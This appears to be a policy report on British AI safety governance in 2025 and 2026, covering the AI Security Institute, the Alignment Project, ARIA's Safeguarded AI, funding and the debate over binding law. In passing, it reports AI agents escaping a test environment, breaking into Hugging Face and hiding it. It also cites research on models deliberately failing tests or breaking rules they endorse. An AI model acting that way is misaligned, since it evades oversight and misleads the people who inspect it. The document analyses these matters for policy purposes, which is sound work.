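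Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He gave it a new team, shared with the Home Office, to study how criminals might use AI for fraud or child sexual abuse. Cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons remained central to the institute's work. The government announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias, and would not focus on freedom of speech either.

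Critics saw the change as political. It came three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The US government removed "safety" from the name of its own institute four months later. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to AISI dropping bias from its remit. Biased software can already harm people, for example by wrongly flagging them for benefit fraud, whereas some of the dangers still in AISI's remit are hypothetical.

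The government said the new name described what the institute already did. Kyle said its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been the focus from the start. From its first year, the institute had tested whether models could help with hacking and weapons, which gives this claim some support.

The critics are right about bias, which the government explicitly ruled out. On alignment, the government's account fits the evidence better. AISI's May 2025 research agenda still included alignment, and the institute launched the Alignment Project two months later. It also did not confine itself to crime and national security. According to its website, it has since published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people.

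Alignment research probably survived in the UK's strategy because loss of control is easy to describe as a security problem. A bank has to guard against both a thief who steals an employee's password and a dishonest employee who already has one. An AI system that pursues the wrong goals while running the bank's computers resembles the dishonest employee. Researchers can therefore present the same work as either safety or security.

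The security label fits an AI system that disables its own monitoring, because that system looks like an attacker. It fits less well when a hospital slowly becomes unable to run without its scheduling system, although the hospital's managers may end up with just as little control. If AISI chose its research only by how well it fitted the label, it could neglect this slower danger.

### Testing and access

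AISI is best known for testing models, often before companies release them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through this testing, and say that safety non-profits around the world use its testing tools. Narayan says AISI had more than a hundred technical experts by October 2026. Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help.

But in September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported a second case within a month.

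By then the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The administration soon dropped its request that developers hold models back, according to a Telegraph report relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI would keep its access, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported. A month later AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch.

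The dispute was short, but it showed that either a company or a foreign government can interrupt AISI's most important work. Most alignment grants are less likely to be interrupted this way because the researchers don't need access to unreleased models.

### Agreements and grants

AISI tries to make access more dependable through agreements with the companies. Besides its agreement with Microsoft, the government signed one with Anthropic on the day it announced the institute's new name. The government's partnership with OpenAI, signed in July 2025, included sharing more technical information with AISI. AISI also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind on monitoring a model's written reasoning and on how AI affects users' wellbeing. Such memorandums set out what each side intends to do and usually create no legal duties. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without testing by AISI, despite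 its agreement.

AISI also does its own research, including on alignment, and pays outsiders to do more. Before the Alignment Project, it had two smaller grant schemes, one for making society more resilient to AI and one for a range of safety and security problems. Both limited grants to £200,000, a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum.

The Alignment Project is AISI's main way of paying outsiders to work on questions that could take many years to answer. Most of its grants last two years or less, so researchers will need other funding to finish the longest projects.

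### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the Alignment Project's public backers, has its own programme on safe AI, called Safeguarded AI. ARIA set aside £59 million for it, more than twice the Alignment Project's funding. The agency funds ambitious research that may well fail, and ministers don't choose its projects.

The two differ mainly in how much they require people to trust an AI system. Safeguarded AI, as ARIA first designed it, would let people use a powerful system without knowing what it "wants". Running an electricity grid is a good example:

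1. Experts write a mathematical model of the grid, including how demand and wind power change.
2. They state what the grid must do. In Britain, for example, the frequency should stay within 1% of 50 hertz.
3. An AI system proposes a way of running the grid, with a proof that the risk of breaking this requirement is below an agreed level.
4. A simpler program, which people can trust, checks the proof. The operators use the proposal only if it passes.

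A system with bad intentions could propose a dangerous plan, but it couldn't supply a valid proof that the plan was safe. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the experts' model of the grid. If they forgot that one storm can bring down several power lines at once, a plan with a correct proof could still lead to a blackout.

The second step is also much harder for some tasks than for others. Engineers can state what a grid must do in a line of mathematics, but nobody knows how to do the same for "give this patient good advice". Alignment research is more useful for tasks like that, because it aims to make the AI system itself reliable. Improvements in AI's ability to prove theorems mostly help with the third step, so the first two may now be the harder part of ARIA's plan.

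ARIA also takes a different kind of risk with its money. A programme director designs each ARIA programme around one central idea, while the Alignment Project divides a smaller sum among 60 teams with different ideas. If proofs are impractical for most real systems, much of ARIA's £59 million will have done little for AI safety. The Alignment Project might still have paid for something important even if most of its grants fail, but a team that finds a promising method may not have enough money to develop it. It makes sense for Britain to fund both, especially as ARIA's staff can see from the Alignment Project's grants which ideas deserve a larger programme.

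### A new prime minister

Keir Starmer's government left office five months after announcing OpenAI's and Microsoft's support. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and John Healey replaced Rachel Reeves as chancellor.

Burnham abolished DSIT, the department that had housed AISI, within days of taking office. AISI and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Science policy went to an enlarged business department. The public bodies behind the Alignment Project all came under DSIT when the fund began, but these changes have split them between departments.

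Ball (2026) warned in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that AI policy had become fragmented. For instance, the business department would oversee AI adoption, while the culture department took over the government's AI incubator. But AISI may have gained from the change, since it now sits close to the prime minister. Narayan also kept the AI brief and began attending Cabinet.

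Several commitments from before July survived. AISI kept its pre-release testing, and nothing suggests that the new government cut its budget or withdrew any alignment grants. Healey also added £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. Reeves, then chancellor, told businesses in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* that the unit behind the fund had already made three investments.

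The Alignment Project's second round is not going ahead, at least in 2026. The fund's shortage of money and staff might have stopped it under Starmer too, but the reorganisation may have contributed. One consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he expected to get nothing done before September or October.

### The £27 million beside AISI's budget

In the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, Reeves gave AISI £240 million. This was part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The plan also included up to £500 million, about twice AISI's funding, for the Sovereign AI Unit to back British AI companies.

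AISI's £240 million is nearly nine times the Alignment Project's £27 million, but the two sums cover different periods. AISI's budget is £60 million a year from April 2026 to March 2030, according to the research budgets that DSIT (2025) published in October. If grantees spend the £27 million over two years, that is £13.5 million a year, or about 22% of AISI's annual budget.

This still overstates the fund's cost to the public, since at most £20.9 million can have come from British public money. That would be about £10.5 million a year, or 17% of AISI's budget, and some of it came from ARIA and UK Research and Innovation.

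The £240 million came to £60 million a year, which was 9% less, before inflation, than the £66 million DSIT had budgeted for AISI in 2025/26. The department described the money as enough to "maintain current operations".

Healey reversed this in October 2026 by promising AISI a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. If AISI receives it over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, its budget will rise by two-thirds, to £100 million a year. Spread over five years, it would add only £24 million a year.

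| Money | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 Spending Review | £240 million | April 2026 to March 2030 | £60 million |
| AISI, October 2026 increase | £120 million | Not stated | £40 million if spread over three years |
| Alignment Project, all backers | £27 million | About two years, if most projects run to full length | £13.5 million |
| ARIA, all programmes | £1,220 million | April 2026 to March 2030 | £305 million |

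The increase alone is almost exactly what Coefficient Giving may give Resolution, and more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. AISI could use it to repeat the first round without help from companies, but the Treasury said the money was for testing, research and technical standards, and did not mention alignment or grants.

### The October 2026 package

The £120 million was part of a package of more than £600 million that the government announced on 24 October, four days before the Budget. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the total at more than £700 million after Healey delivered the Budget. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that the package followed incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused security problems during tests, which put governments under pressure to act.

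HM Treasury listed four investments under the heading "AI Security", worth £415 million in total: £120 million for AISI, £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". About 70% of the money is therefore for protecting the country from attacks and disease, often with the help of AI, rather than for studying AI systems themselves.

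That is a reasonable way to spend it, because better defences are useful whether an attack comes from a criminal, a hostile state or an out-of-control AI system, and they can be built before alignment is solved. They can't replace alignment research, though, because a system that people have chosen to trust with a hospital or a power station is already inside the defences.

The Treasury wrote that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand new threats, and that the package would help drive adoption. Ministers had made much the same argument about public trust in February.

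### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The largest single project in the security package is an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million between them, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026):

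- OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, together with access to its most capable relevant models.
- Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support.

Like the Alignment Project, the lab will be supported by public money and company contributions but not run by the companies. It will be an independent non-profit, and the government hopes to attract philanthropic money too. But the companies are supplying, at face value, up to two-thirds of the lab's £300 million, while OpenAI's grant was only about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding. OpenAI's new pledge is almost 18 times its February one.

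The pledge's face value is misleading because none of the companies' contribution is cash, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. If credits made up the whole £200 million, and credits that sell for £1 cost the companies 25p to supply, the pledge would cost them £50 million. The lab also can't use credits to pay biologists or buy freezers, so public money will have to cover most of its other costs. Credits are still worth more to this lab than to many alignment researchers, because the project's purpose is to use frontier models.

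Concerns about independence also apply to the lab, but less strongly than to AISI. The lab's first tasks are to detect diseases and develop treatments, so it won't have to judge whether its supporters' models are safe. It could still become dependent on those companies if its scientists build all their tools around models that the companies later withdraw or make more expensive. Having two main suppliers reduces that risk, and Google DeepMind may provide access to its models too.

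Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, made a similar pledge that month. It promised $250 million (about £186 million) in computing over five years for research at British universities on the safety and security of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). At $50 million a year, the pledge is several times the Alignment Project's annual spending, but again the universities will need money from elsewhere to pay the researchers.

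These pledges were clearer than Microsoft's in February, because the public knows roughly what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have promised, in what form, and in Nvidia's case for how long. According to Stan, the government has still not named a director, site or starting date for the Biosecurity Lab, or said what period its own £100 million will cover.

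## Whether funding research can stand in for binding rules

These pledges are all voluntary, and no British law requires the companies to keep their frontier models under control or even to let AISI examine them. The Labour Party promised a law on frontier AI before it won the 2024 election, but its government had not introduced one by early December 2026.

Supporters of voluntary cooperation argue that it gives Britain access to models, expertise and influence abroad, and that Britain could lose all three by legislating early. Supporters of binding rules argue that nobody can call AI "under control" while its developers have no legal duty to keep it that way. The Alignment Project is compatible with both views, but ministers can offer it as an alternative to law only if research can achieve what law would.

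### The promised bill

Labour promised in its manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment in the 2024 King's Speech, which sets out planned laws. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reported in October that the government had still not legislated on this and had relied instead on summits and on institutions that test AI.

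Parliament did pass one related measure, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used these powers when Rough wrote. The powers look like a poor substitute for the promised bill because they mainly concern what users get models to produce, such as fake sexual images of real people, while the manifesto was about how companies build the most powerful models.

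AISI has no powers to make up for the missing law. Suppose its testers conclude that a new model hides its mistakes from the people supervising it, and the developer replies that the test was unrealistic. The developer can still release the model. AISI could publish a warning and ministers could appeal to the chief executive, but no law written for the purpose would let them stop the release.

### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover

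The government does have a bill on cyber security, which was still going through Parliament at the end of November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would:

- toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water;
- extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT;
- require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours;
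- increase the fines for those that cut corners.

These duties fall on organisations that might suffer an attack. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their test environment, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. If they had broken into a British hospital instead, the bill would have required the hospital to report the attack. Nothing in the government's description of the bill suggests that OpenAI would have had to report the escape. A developer with a data centre in Britain might come under the new rules, but apparently for the security of the building and its computers, not for the behaviour of the developer's models.

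The bill also leaves a gap in the government's own defences because it doesn't cover government services. On 27 November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take services offline, and investigators thought the attackers had used AI tools. The government responded by promising an amendment that would commit it only to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services.

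### The argument for cooperation

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, defended the government's approach at a London defence think tank on 28 April 2026. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) called a pause in AI development a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. She argued that if Britain retreated, other nations would exploit the technology to their own advantage, and that Britain should instead make itself a partner other countries can't do without.

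Kendall used AISI as an example. When Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model could find unknown software weaknesses, AISI tested the claim, and its analysis attracted attention worldwide. AISI did this without any legal power over Anthropic. Kendall expected Britain to use the same expertise to help set international standards, starting with testing guidance that a network of similar institutes would publish in July.

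But a pause is much more drastic than most of the rules under discussion. A law could require testing and incident reporting while development continued, so Kendall's objection to a pause does not apply to every binding rule. Kendall praised Britain's "pragmatic not dogmatic" approach to regulation, but did not say what downsides legislation might have.

Supporters of cooperation can argue that binding rules could leave the government knowing less about the most dangerous systems. Most leading developers are American, and Britain is only one of their markets. A company that disliked a British law could delay or withhold its models in Britain and stop showing unreleased ones to AISI. The most dangerous systems might still reach Britain through foreign suppliers or criminals.

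A comparison with nuclear power also helps their case. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, one peer pointed out that private companies are developing AI, whereas the early nuclear work took place in government laboratories (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Officials therefore have to learn much of what they need to know from the companies, and rules written before they do could be bad. For example, a bill drafted in 2024 might have focused on chatbots and overlooked agents that escape from tests.

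The peer wanted legislation. The peer thought governments were holding back because the United States feared falling behind China and Britain feared that legislation would slow its growth, as it believed had happened in Europe. The peer also complained that the government was passing laws on cyber security but hesitating over AI safety.

By September, ministers were defending cooperation less firmly. Narayan (2026) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which allows for a law but offers no date or draft.

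### The argument for legal duties

Narayan's letter went to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Three weeks later Byrne opened an inquiry into AI safety. "We cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control," he said, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee about the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to their evidence.

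The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat members, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The MPs praise AISI's work but point out that AISI "is not a regulator". They write that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will learn of an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI thinks a model is more dangerous than its developer does.

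The most persuasive argument for binding rules is that voluntary cooperation works best when a company has little to lose by it. A developer racing a competitor to launch has most reason to skip a test when it expects bad results, which is also when the public most needs the test. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without testing by AISI shows that a company can withdraw its cooperation, although there is no evidence that Anthropic did so to hide a danger.

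Like Narayan in February, the committee also says that Britain will get the full benefit of AI only if people trust it. It puts the possible gain at up to £38 billion of extra output a year, based on OECD estimates. Narayan offered research as the answer to distrust, but the committee recommends laws, including a general duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for people whom AI affects, and criminal penalties for misuse.

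A general duty would partly answer the worry that legislation will go out of date, because Parliament would not have to list every dangerous behaviour in advance. A developer whose agents escaped in some new way could still have failed in its duty. But courts or a regulator would need to decide what a careful developer should have done, which is difficult when researchers don't know how to control much more capable systems. Applying the duty would therefore depend partly on the kind of research the Alignment Project funds.

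Other parliamentarians had reached similar conclusions. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident. She also objected that Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic and meant to keep both posts. ARIA and Anthropic both back the Alignment Project. Clifford's two roles show one drawback of governing by cooperation, which is that the state depends on people who know the companies well, and some of them end up working for both the state and the companies.

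The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) mostly covers harms that AI already causes. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. It also found that developers can too easily pass legal responsibility to their customers. For example, an employer might have to compensate workers whom an AI system wrongly marked for discipline, even if only the developer could have found the fault. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain.

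Alignment research would do little about most of these harms. A prison service can buy a system that works exactly as specified and still use it to profile prisoners unfairly. AISI no longer works on bias either, so people harmed in this way need legal rights more than better-aligned models.

British legislation would have limited reach, which weakens the case for it. The business committee acknowledges that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the best models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't easily inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. It would have even less control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's help. These limits are a good reason to seek international rules as well, but they don't justify leaving AISI without powers over companies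 that do business in Britain.

### AISI's letter and Burnham's response

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks. AISI published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The official record is the committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). Byrne (2026) published a transcript of his own exchange with Burnham in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

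The directors' main judgement was that, if development continued on its current course, AI might outpace people's ability to supervise and control it, and serious harm could follow. They remained "highly uncertain" about this. They said AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were also highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which is called recursive self-improvement.

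Burnham added that this prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed those words to AISI's letter, but in the official transcript they are Burnham's own comment between two quotations. This matters a little because his comment sounded more certain than the passages he read out.

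According to the same Reuters report, the directors wrote in the letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI had given much the same reason for starting the Alignment Project in July 2025. Sixteen months and £27 million in awards later, AISI's directors still didn't think the problem was solved. The grantees had barely begun, so this is no criticism of them, but ministers can't yet cite the research as a reason for doing without rules.

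Burnham set out a core principle, "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and proposed four guardrails for international agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested to MPs that some of these experts might work inside the companies.
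4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for purposes such as science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States will hand over the presidency. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, where ministers from several departments can take decisions together. This could help now that responsibility for AI is spread across Whitehall. But the committee is meant to unlock AI's opportunities as well as manage it safely, so ministers will continue the old argument about growth there.

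The official statement contains no promise of a frontier AI bill. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The government had become far more worried about AI since Kendall's speech, but it had not given itself any new power over the developers.

### From "under control" to "must always retain control"

Burnham's principle drops the first two terms of the fund's February aim, "safe, secure and under control", and turns the third into a requirement. Researchers can work towards an aim for years and fail to reach it, whereas "must always" allows no exceptions.

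The new wording also specifies that humans keep control but not which humans, so control by a dictator or a company's chief executive would satisfy it. Burnham partly dealt with this by adding that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, which the February slogan did not mention.

If Burnham meant the principle literally, a company that wanted to build a much more capable system would first need good grounds for thinking that people could always control it. AISI's directors say there is no reliable evidence that today's techniques would be adequate. Until researchers find better ones, the company would have to wait, which comes close to the pause that Kendall called a betrayal. Opinion had moved toward a pause by October, when Rough reported that governments and major developers were discussing whether to slow AI down. But Burnham didn't call for a slowdown, and other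 governments may treat his principle as an aspiration, much like the February phrase.

### Which guardrails need law, and which need research

The ten gaps that the business committee found in Britain's framework help show what each guardrail would require. Nine match a particular guardrail fairly well. The tenth, the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risks, affects all four.

| Guardrail | What it mainly needs | Gaps the committee found |
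|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can step in | Research for the first half, both for the second | Weak controls on training and use inside companies; no power to halt deployment |
| Openness and incident reports | Law | No mandatory reporting; too little protection for whistleblowers |
| Independent checks | Both | No legal right of access to models; no independent verification of safety claims; no required evidence before release |
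| A force for good, kept from bad actors | Mostly law | Too few safeguards for releases that can't be reversed; weak liability and redress |

Making AI do what people want is the alignment problem. Developers don't yet know how to solve it, and a law requiring them to do so wouldn't change that. The Alignment Project contributes most to this problem, although Burnham's statement doesn't mention the project.

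Stopping a misbehaving AI system takes both research and law. Researchers have to find ways to detect the misbehavior and stop the system safely, and the law has to give someone the authority to do so, even if the developer would lose money. The law would also have to apply before release. If a company uses a model internally to build the next one, a test just before launch comes too late to catch what may have gone wrong during development.

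Openness depends much less on new science. A company knows when its agents have broken into somebody else's computers, and a law could require it to tell the government within a day. Research would help only with failures that nobody has noticed, such as a model that successfully deceives its developers.

Companies that share information voluntarily can also choose what to withhold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence behind it because publication might have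 helped competitors.

Anthropic's reason may be genuine, and the company did let outside experts see the evidence, which is more than the law required. But it also decided what everyone else could read about a question that the prime minister now considers urgent. A law could let a regulator see trade secrets in confidence and judge whether a redaction was justified.

Independent checks need a legal right of access, because companies can otherwise refuse them, and they also need better tests. Bergemann and colleagues showed in their work for the Alignment Project that a capable system may have a reason to fail a test deliberately. Baines and colleagues found that models could endorse a set of rules in conversation and then break them. Either behaviour could mislead an inspector with full legal powers. Without research, inspections might give people unwarranted confidence in a system.

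The last guardrail, keeping models from bad actors, is the furthest from the fund's work, since an aligned model may still obey a criminal. It requires security against theft, limits on who can use the most dangerous abilities, and decisions about open-weight releases, which a developer can't recall once people have downloaded them. Researchers can make safeguards harder to remove, but whether to allow a release is a political decision.

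### Reactions and what comes next

Byrne welcomed the principles, which he said echoed his committee's report, but asked whether the companies would comply with them, given Anthropic's redactions. Burnham replied that the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him that intervention was needed. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. If the companies do want rules, there is much less reason to fear that legislation would drive them away. But wanting intervention in general is much easier than accepting a particular law, and Burnham didn't report that any of them had agreed to the four guardrails.

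In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) doubted that the timetable would hold, judging by Burnham's first four months in office. Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Kendall had said in April that AI capabilities were doubling every four months. She didn't explain how to measure that, but at that rate they would grow eightfold in the year before the summit.

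The Compact might reach American and Chinese developers that British law can't, because both countries belong to the G20, but G20 agreements are normally political promises. The business committee wants a convention on AI safety, which could bind the countries that ratified it, and is collecting evidence on how Britain might secure one in 2027. The US position will matter a great deal to either plan. The American delegation in Delhi rejected global governance of AI outright, though Burnham pointed out to MPs that President Trump himself had used the word "guardrails".

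As of early December, the government's next steps were still about defence. On 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack left them unable to use their first, and ministers planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan a week later.
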